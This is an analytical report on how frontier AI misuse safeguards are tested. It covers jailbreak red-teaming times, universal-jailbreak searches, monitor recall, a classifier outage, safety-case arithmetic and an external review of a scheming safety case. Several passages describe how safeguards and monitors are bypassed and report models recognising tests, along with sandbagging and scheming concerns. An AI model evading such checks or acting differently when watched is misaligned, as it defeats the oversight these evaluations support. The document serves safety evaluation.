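Anthropic answers that jailbreaks usually make a model less useful. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model and a working jailbreak made by an expert. The jailbreak group did not do significantly better than the internet group, even with an extra day, while the group with the unprotected model did much better than both.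 This is useful evidence that defeating the safeguards does not restore everything a model can do. But groups of eight could be too small to detect a moderate benefit, and the trial lasted days, while Anthropic's threat model covers weeks or months. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as weak.

Quick repair also depends on noticing the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an April 2026 case in which a few contractors obtained unauthorized access to Anthropic's models. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block dangerous biology.

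In a larger failure, the biology classifiers did not run for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the records that would have revealed the gap. In its 2025 report, Anthropic had said it expected classifier outages to be rare but considered them worse than periods when a universal jailbreak was available.

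When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse and judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. It also concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist. An attacker would have needed only a job with a contractor to use these platforms, not persistence, and Anthropic acknowledged that they could probably have got one.

### Well-funded groups

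The ASL-3 standard addressed people with basic technical training and did not guarantee protection against every well-funded group. Anthropic reserved a higher level, which it had not yet defined, for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The standard's rules against theft of the weights excluded states that specifically targeted the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm these attackers could do.

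The argument for concentrating on novices is that there are many more of them. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the threat behind the 2025 standard as large numbers of people gaining access to unguarded models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also assumed that AI would make little difference to well-resourced groups seeking known weapons, because those groups could already make them. thezvi objects that making a possible task much easier still matters.

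Resolving this disagreement requires knowing how many novices and well-funded groups would attempt an attack, not just which of them could manage without AI. Suppose Model M raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack from 0.1% to 1%, and a well-funded group's from 10% to 15%. The novice's chance grows tenfold, but it rises by only 0.9 percentage points, while the group's rises by 5. Novices then account for most of the added risk only if those who try outnumber such groups by at least about six to one, which may well be true.

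### What replaced the phrase

Anthropic dropped the phrase "robust to persistent attempts" when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. For known chemical and biological weapons, it now recommends that developers make a strong case that their measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". This changes the focus from how hard an attacker tries to how reliably and for how long the attacker succeeds. A safeguard that fails occasionally can meet the new wording more easily, although Anthropic had already interpreted the old phrase in a similar way in 2025.

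Anthropic changed its wording more than its working method. In its February 2026 risk report, it still assessed the threat from known weapons by looking at how often effective public jailbreaks were available and how it fixed them. But version 3.4 no longer requires the company to state in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range.

In its recommendations on new kinds of weapons, Anthropic gives a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities as an example of a well-resourced attacker. Anthropic's own, more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. In May 2026 it narrowed the threshold for this category from models that can "significantly help" such attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said in August that its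 models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the earlier wording, that admission might have been enough to trigger the stricter recommendation.

Anthropic still requires its classifiers to resist jailbreaks. In 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, which it later rewrote to allow more harmless uses. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Because it was uncertain about its safeguards, the company blocked more legitimate biology to leave a wider safety margin while it continued its research.

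Anthropic's risk reports now give an overall level of risk instead of declaring a model robust. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible, though thezvi notes that no strict definition seems to separate "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic also raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had overlooked the contractor platforms where the classifiers were not running.

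## From safeguard tests to an estimate of remaining risk

Model M's developer believes that 10% of capable attackers would get harmful help despite the model's safeguards. The developer cannot observe that share before release and has to infer it from stand-ins such as hired experts, competition entrants, attack software and old conversations. Each stand-in covers only some of the safeguards and some of the attackers, so the developer also needs assumptions about how to combine the results. Different assumptions can change whether the remaining risk is judged low enough to permit deployment.

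### Why OpenAI stopped re-running capability tests

A simple way to check safeguards is to give the protected model the same test that showed the unprotected model was dangerous. If the score falls below the threshold, the safeguards seem to work. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it called this approach "flawed" and chose to assess each safeguard separately, but it did not explain the flaw.

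Capability tests use undisguised questions, so a model can score badly just by refusing to answer. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report released with the model in 2026, OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-5.4 had scored 65% on a test of the practical knowledge behind biological weapons. The score rose to 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The difference shows that GPT-5.4 refused some questions, but not what it would do for someone who had found a way around the refusals.

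OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a series of hacking tasks using the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found, with the systems that block dangerous answers switched off. The model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. A jailbreak can therefore preserve almost all of the ability that seemed to be gone when a test was re-run.

A re-run test also does not measure the effect of safeguards that work over days or weeks, such as account bans and repairs. OpenAI's framework now suggests different evidence for each kind of defense. It suggests measuring how often attackers with given resources succeed for refusals, detection rates and response times for monitoring, and the number of accounts a tester can open without detection for identity checks.

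### What each kind of evidence measures and misses

Expert red-teaming is the most direct test of refusals and filters. Skilled testers usually succeed in the end, so the useful result is how long they took. But Davies (2025) calls time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacks companies' models. The time taken depends on the testers' skill and luck, and a small team tries only some of the methods that the public would. Testers may also record a success whenever the model complies, but UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

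Public bounties and competitions bring in many more people, but the developer often doesn't know how many attempts were made and so can't calculate a success rate. UK AISI reported that an exercise with the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That number shows that there are many flaws, but it doesn't measure what fraction of capable attackers would defeat a particular product. The developer and the public may also disagree about what counts as a success. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that the jailbreak wasn't real. A developer that wants to use a competition as evidence has to define success before anyone enters.

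Automated attacks are cheaper to repeat than human testing. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one at first succeeded on 10% of the hacking tasks with all the safeguards running, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. But the 0% applies only to an attack that OpenAI had already studied, and human testers kept finding others. Attack software also improves, so a clean result from an older program may no longer be strong evidence that the safeguards work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

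The two basic measures of a monitor are recall, the share of harmful conversations it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI reported recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on GPT-5.6, but did not report precision. It measured recall on a deliberately difficult mixture of real and invented conversations, so the share of attackers who would escape could differ from the 5.2% and 19.4% of harmful conversations the monitor missed. An attacker who needs a hundred answers gives the monitor many chances to flag them, though one who knows how to avoid the monitor may escape every time.

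A monitor with high recall can still be useless for banning people if its precision is low. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations with Model M are harmful, and that its monitor flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,000 false alarms for 95 correct ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct. If staff can review only 1,000 flags, chosen at random, they will find about nine of the harmful conversations. Cybersecurity is especially prone to this problem because professionals who test a company's defenses deliberately imitate criminals. Anthropic notes that the two differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. It planned to block such work on Fable 5 even for legitimate users until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

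A monitor may also do worse on misconduct that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the monitor the company uses internally to detect misaligned behavior. On 21 real cases of serious misbehavior, level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the monitor recognized the severity 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed each category of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions in turn, to simulate misbehavior the company had not anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Staff mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4, so they would probably have missed most of these cases. OpenAI was developing further checks to flag unusual lower-level cases for staff.

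Time to repair measures how long a known weakness stays open. It leaves out the time before anyone notices the weakness, and a quick repair may stop one version of an attack but not similar ones.

Records of real misuse involve real attackers, but they include only the misuse that someone detected. A single fault can disable both a safeguard and the records of its failure, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure. Even if Model M had no safeguards and the yearly risk were 5.0 in 1,000, there would be a 95% chance of ten years without a severe event. If the safeguards worked as its developer claims, the chance would be 99%, so ten years without a severe event would be little evidence that they work.

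### Deriving Model M's bypass share

Model M's developer combines its test results in two steps. In its tests, 25% of capable attackers get past the refusals and filters. Account monitoring then misses 40% of them, and the rest lose their accounts before they get enough help to matter. This gives the figure used so far:

**bypass share = 25% × 40% = 10%**

At that share, the release adds 0.4 in 1,000 to the yearly risk and stays within the limit of 0.5.

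Multiplying the rates is valid only if the 40% describes people who have already defeated the refusals and filters. If the skill they used to do that also helps them avoid monitoring, the monitoring might miss 80% of them. The bypass share would then be 20%, the release would add 0.8 in 1,000, and Model M would fail.

The developer could easily underestimate the risk by testing monitoring on attackers of all abilities. Suppose monitoring missed 40% of them overall, but 80% of the most skilled quarter and about 27% of the rest. If only the most skilled quarter get past the first layer, using the 40% average would underestimate the risk by half, even though every measurement was correct. With 25% of attackers getting past the first layer, the model stays within its limit only if monitoring misses no more than half of them.

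OpenAI tries to prevent its layers of safeguards from sharing weaknesses. For biology, it trained GPT-5.6's refusals of harmful requests separately from its classifiers. But the second stage of its monitoring system still depends on the first. Fast classifiers flag conversations about dangerous subjects, and a slower, more thorough model examines only those, so it can't catch a conversation the classifiers miss. OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6 account for this because they cover the two stages together.

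A developer can avoid multiplying separate estimates for each layer by having the same testers try to defeat every layer in one attempt. OpenAI did this for refusals and real-time blocking in automated tests on hacking tasks, with hundreds of steps per task. Account bans are harder to include, because they act over a longer period and testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks.

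### What zero successes in 60 attempts proves

Suppose 60 testers each attack all of Model M's safeguards and none succeeds. The bypass share, the fraction *p* of attackers who would succeed, could still be above zero. The chance that 60 independent attackers all fail is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. Statisticians would therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the bypass share. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound.

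If the bypass share is 5%, the release adds 0.2 in 1,000, well within the limit. It would take 23 failed bypass attempts in a row to put the upper bound on that share below the 12.5% allowed for Model M, and 299 to put it below 1%.

These bounds assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by testers who work together rarely are, because the testers learn the same methods, share ideas and abandon the same approaches. If six people each make ten similar attempts, the results may provide little more evidence than six independent attempts, for which the upper bound is 39%. At 39%, Model M would add a risk of almost 1.6 in 1,000, more than three times its limit.

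The testers' attempts also have to resemble real attacks. The bypass share is the share of attackers who succeed, however many attempts they make. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, someone who makes 60 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need as much time as a real attacker would spend. They also need to be at least as skilled as the attackers and have the same access to tools, leaked information and jailbreaks for sale.

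Real attackers aren't independent of one another either. Once one publishes a universal jailbreak, the others can use it, and the bypass share can jump from almost zero to almost 100%. Sixty failed attacks before release provide little evidence about how often that will happen.

### How long outside testers take

UK AISI has the most extensive public results on deployed safeguards. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In its report on models released up to October 2025, UK AISI said it had found one for every system it tested. OpenAI has since published some of its results.

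| System tested | Type of misuse | Expert time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems released six months apart | Biological | 10 minutes, using a publicly known attack | UK AISI |
| Later of the two | Biological | More than 7 hours, using a new attack | UK AISI |
| One well-defended model in 2025 | Biological | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
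| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | Often a matter of hours, in every round of testing | OpenAI |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is progress, and UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. But progress is uneven across companies. Davies reported that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to defeat, while those from others took about five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were much easier to defeat, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls.

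The strength of safeguards seems to depend mainly on how much work a company puts into them. In a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the model that monitors it is weaker.

Real attacks may take more or less time than these tests did. UK AISI's testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. When testing GPT-5.6, they could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave them versions of its models without certain safeguards and let them switch off individual defenses. But UK AISI is one team with limited time, and the developer's safeguards have to withstand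 everyone who tries.

The GPT-5.6 results matter most for OpenAI's argument. Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries mainly about universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps. UK AISI found jailbreaks that worked throughout long tasks, including finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. These jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's abilities, which weakens, at least for cybersecurity, Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks usually make a model less useful.

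Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. It also fixed everything that four private testing organizations found in more than a month of work. UK AISI still expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks. With GPT-5.5, a configuration error had prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final repairs worked. OpenAI did not publish, for either model, how long an expert would need to defeat the released version's safeguards.

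### Turning effort into risk

A figure in hours is not yet a risk. In a paper written partly by UK AISI staff, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could convert one into the other. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their imaginary developer must show that its safeguarded assistant keeps the expected increase in harm from such people below a chosen threshold. It proceeds in six steps:

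1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Skilled testers try to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. Each tester's results form a curve that shows how many requests they fulfilled after a given time.
3. The developer adds the cost of account bans. It does not actually ban the testers, but tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.
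4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how much time the safeguards would cost an attacker.
5. Experts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they are willing to spend on it, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success would cause.
6. The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the expected harm if it released no assistant.

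The calculation in the last step has the form

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

where *R* is the expected yearly harm, *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how many attackers would spend that long. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience.

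In the formula, safeguards stretch *p*(*t*) over a longer time. An attacker who gets a given number of answers has the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but takes longer to get them. Safeguards therefore reduce risk only to the extent that attackers give up before getting those answers.

Suppose an attacker has no chance of success without AI, and reaches a 10% chance after 20 days with an unprotected Model M. Working longer does not improve the odds. The safeguards add another 40 days, so the attacker needs 60. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60 days, the average chance of success falls from 5% to 0.5%. The safeguards remove 90% of the added risk, as a bypass share of 10% would.

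The result depends heavily on how long attackers persist. If 10% of them would persist for 60 days, twice the share the experts estimated, the equivalent bypass share is 20%. Model M then adds 0.8 in 1,000 and fails, although none of the test results have changed.

Estimating the remaining risk from safeguard tests is the weakest part of the method. Red-teaming can measure how much delay the safeguards cause, but not how many would-be attackers exist or when they would give up. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts' estimates for both, and expert judgment is also their only evidence that the set of requests is representative. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution where a verdict depends on its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A reviewer can at least use it to see which guesses matter most.

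The method also makes six simplifying assumptions. The paper acknowledges that some are false, but argues that a developer can choose its estimates cautiously enough to compensate. That would be difficult if several of the assumptions failed together.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| An attack succeeds only after at least two weeks of work | A few good answers are enough for a faster attack |
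| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | News of a jailbreak attracts many attackers at once |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share methods |
| The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes | It also makes a successful attack more destructive |
| Attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards | They ask the easy questions and get the rest elsewhere |
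| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | They collect months' worth of answers while a jailbreak works |

Clymer and colleagues also take precautions against weak testing. The developer they describe hires testers for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them for success, and replaces those who do much worse than the rest. The testers own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to delay a release. The developer also makes several variations of each successful jailbreak and gives them to different testers to see how well its repairs work in more than one case.

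Testing continues after release. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example figures, a sudden universal jailbreak made every safeguard useless, and the risk took three months to exceed the threshold because attackers still needed time to complete their work. However, the simulation did not include any increase in attempted attacks caused by the jailbreak, and the one-month deadline was arbitrary.

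This approach probably cannot handle attacks that take only a few days, as its authors accept. It is therefore better suited to biological weapons than to hacking. In one UK AISI test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenses, and breaking into it would fall far short of severe harm. But if an AI system can do such work without waiting for its user, a month may be far too long to leave a jailbreak unfixed.

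### When the model recognizes a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Clymer and colleagues thought this assumption was reasonable for misuse risks. A model with harmful goals of its own would have little reason to help a novice build a weapon, and the models of the time did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety tests.

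There is now more evidence that models notice when they are being tested, but little evidence that they deliberately underperform to hide dangerous abilities. UK AISI examined more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that reasoned about underperforming on purpose. But in a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of recognizing an alignment test in 22.1% of samples. The figures for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%. In a later comparison, Apollo reported 16% for GPT-5.6 and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two figures for GPT-5.5 show that the rate can vary widely with the version and the tests. Apollo can count recognition only when a model states it, so GPT-5.6 may have recognized fewer tests or stated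 it less often.

In misuse tests, a model may refuse a tester it recognizes but help a real attacker. Suppose Model M recognizes 16% of its tests and always refuses in them. The 25% of testers who got past its refusals and filters must then all come from the other 84%. This means that about 30% of attackers would get through if the model doesn't take them for testers, and the release would add 0.48 in 1,000, just below the limit. If Model M recognized 43% of its tests, 44% of these attackers would get through, and the release would add 0.70 in 1,000, which is over the limit. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since a model that notices a test may not change its behavior, and Apollo's rates come from tests of alignment rather than safeguards.

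Developers can reduce the problem by basing tests on real use. To look for misaligned behavior in GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model continue recorded coding sessions from its own employees, with a simulator standing in for outside systems. Another model, asked to pick the original session from two versions, was right only 52.5% of the time, little better than chance. This approach is harder to apply to misuse because developers can copy only the real attacks they have already detected.

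## The documents that support an approval

The people who approve a release rarely run the tests themselves. They rely on a decision file, which is a set of reports that explain what the model can do, which safeguards protect it, and why the remaining risk is small enough. A reviewer has to check the reasoning in this file as well as the evidence, because a developer can report every test accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

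### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI divides its file into a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, an arrangement it modeled partly on Anthropic's. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and any observations that affect how to interpret them. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers both the results and how sound the tests were. It can then decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study.

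A reviewer reads this report mainly to find reasons the scores might be too low. One possible reason is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

The Safeguards Report has four fields. Model M's might look like this, with illustrative entries:

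| Field | Entry for Model M | What a reviewer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to severe harm, each matched to safeguards | A novice plans a biological attack; refusals, filters and account monitoring stand in the way | Whether a plausible route is missing, such as theft of the weights |
| How well the safeguards work | 25% of attackers get past the refusals and filters; monitoring misses 40% | Who the testers were, and whether they faced all the safeguards at once |
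| Residual risk | 1.4 in 1,000 a year, of which the release adds 0.4 | Whether the figure follows from the first two fields |
| Notable limitations | No tester worked for more than two weeks | Whether a limitation could change the verdict |

For misalignment, OpenAI lists five claims that a developer might make:

- The model can't carry out harmful tasks on its own.
- It applies human values even in unfamiliar situations.
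- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions.
- It lacks the permissions or connections it would need to do damage.

Claims about a model's permissions and claims about its values need very different evidence. An engineer can inspect the permissions, but a developer has to generalize from tested situations to show that the model applies human values in unfamiliar ones.

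OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing. A reviewer then has to check that the old report still applies to the new product. For example, letting customers retrain a model could make earlier results irrelevant. Under its newer governance framework, OpenAI also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. For Model M, one such condition would be someone publishing a universal jailbreak.

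### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A safety case must explain how the evidence supports the verdict, whereas a developer can fill in every field of a report without doing so. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a company that has not defined "unacceptable" has no standard for its safety case to meet.

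The safety case Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers only the danger that the model might secretly work against its developer. In its risk reports, Anthropic rates each of several dangers and weighs the risks against the benefits. It had earlier promised something closer to a safety case for misalignment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

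Of these documents, Google DeepMind's has the logic that is easiest to check, because it states each step separately. Anthropic's reports give a fuller picture of a release, but an overall rating such as "low" can hide an oversight, like the contractor platforms that Anthropic missed in February 2026.

### A safety case for Model M

A safety case starts with a top claim, which it divides into sub-claims that evidence can support. It also states its assumptions, which the argument needs but the evidence does not establish. A short case for Model M, with illustrative numbers, could read as follows:

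| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing Model M through the developer's own service adds no more than 0.5 in 1,000 to the yearly risk of a severe event from misuse |
| Sub-claim 1 | Without safeguards, the release would add 4.0 in 1,000 |
| Evidence | Experts' estimates |
| Sub-claim 2 | 25% of capable attackers get past the refusals and filters |
| Evidence | 15 of 60 testers did so |
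| Sub-claim 3 | Monitoring misses 40% of the attackers who get past the refusals and filters |
| Evidence | With the refusals and filters switched off, monitoring missed 24 of the same 60 testers |
| Argument | 4.0 × 25% × 40% = 0.4 in 1,000, which is below the limit |
| Assumptions | The testers resemble real attackers, and attackers who succeed are no more dangerous than those who fail |

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters challenge the evidence, for example by showing that the testers were less skilled than real attackers. Others challenge the reasoning that leads from the evidence to a claim.

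Suppose a reviewer learns that the developer trained the filters and the monitoring on the same examples of dangerous requests. A disguised request that gets past one may also get past the other. The reviewer asks how monitoring performed on the 15 testers who got past the refusals and filters, and learns that it missed 12. So 12 of the 60 testers, or 20%, defeated all the safeguards. The release would add 0.8 in 1,000, and the top claim is false.

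Both test results in the table are still correct, but the result for all 60 testers does not support sub-claim 3. A reviewer who checked each number against the test records, but not whether the result supported the sub-claim, would have approved the release.

The developer could retrain the monitoring on different examples and test it again. The estimate would fall within the limit only if monitoring missed no more than 7 of the 15 testers, and even then it would be very uncertain because there were so few testers. The developer could also limit the release to vetted users and make a new case for that narrower use.

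### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It has two branches:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on tests that stand in for them.

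If both branches hold, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are. Google DeepMind therefore doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be harder.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this argument by six reviewers from outside the company, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that co-author Robin Bloomfield had helped to develop. The method aims for confidence that no credible remaining doubt could overturn. The reviewers looked for defeaters at every step, judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim, and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment.

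Some of the problems the reviewers found were in the top claim. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any incident causing losses of more than $1 billion. Google DeepMind also had not specified which tools and safeguards counted as part of the system. The case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether that meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear how long the case would remain valid. A model's lack of awareness of its own situation supports the case, but this awareness makes a model more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to build it.

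The reviewers also attacked the first branch. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same level of stealth. The reviewers offered two counterexamples:

- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
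- In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. However, the Knight Capital loss was below the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition, and both events were accidents. A scheming model would have to find such an opening and use it deliberately. The CrowdStrike example still shows that one approved change can do enormous damage, and Google DeepMind's case did not rule out a model causing harm this way.

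For the second branch, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if Google DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show the relevant abilities on these tests. They found weak support for the broader claim that it lacked those abilities in actual use, because a model could also fail if the tests were too narrow or if it was sandbagging. They did not put numbers on these judgments because they considered them too subjective.

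According to one counter-case, people may not be able to oversee AI as they oversee employees, because AI systems work faster, produce more than people can check, and can all fail in the same way. According to another, product tests are not enough without evidence about how the company develops and manages its systems. Google DeepMind had itself identified some defeaters, but it had not estimated the risk from them or explained why that risk was acceptable.

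These findings do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research. They had little contact with the company, and some of the missing analysis may exist but be unpublished. They praised the case as unusually open about its structure and weaknesses, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind alone.

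The review shows a weakness in letting developers judge their own cases. Google DeepMind labeled its evidence about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy. Developers have little reason to look for counterexamples to a premise that seems obvious to them. Barrett and colleagues still want developers to write their own cases and take responsibility for them, but they want outsiders to challenge those cases. They recommend that reviewers form their own view of the main dangers before reading the developer's.

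This review took about four person-months for a single round, without a full reply from the developer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 a few months apart, so a three-month review of one model might barely finish before the next came out. The closest comparable work the reviewers knew of was METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Departures from established practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that much of the research on frontier AI safety cases uses the term without following the method behind it. Researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that experience is no reason to trust AI developers' safety cases if they leave out the techniques those industries use.

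Their main objection is that the AI literature concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas in established practice engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because engineers reduced the danger at each stage of design, not just because they did not crash in tests. An equivalent AI case would explain, for example, how the developer changed a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons, or why it chose a design whose reasoning is harder to read.

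They also criticize how some AI cases are built. In one, the claim that a system "poses no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They object to dividing a case into separate parts for stages such as early training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. And they disagree with the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, since a more dangerous system needs a more careful organization.

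The comparison with aircraft has limits because an engineer can often calculate how a part will behave from its design, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it. AI cases will therefore probably have to rely more on tests, at least for now. But developers still need to record their training decisions, and a product's unpredictability is a reason to start looking for hazards earlier. The AI literature is also less uniform than the criticism may suggest. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss safety work throughout a system's life, though only briefly.

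### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

An older criticism is that safety cases tend to confirm what their authors already believe. The best-known example is the safety case for Britain's fleet of Nimrod military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

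The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, including fuel reaching hot pipes. The people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave also concluded that the independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, had not checked the work properly.

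AI developers could make a similar mistake by treating the absence of a catastrophe with earlier models as evidence that the next model is safe. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely justify a decision already made. They report that the AI researcher Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They also cite Bowen and colleagues, who object that a developer could present one convincing case and then stop testing.

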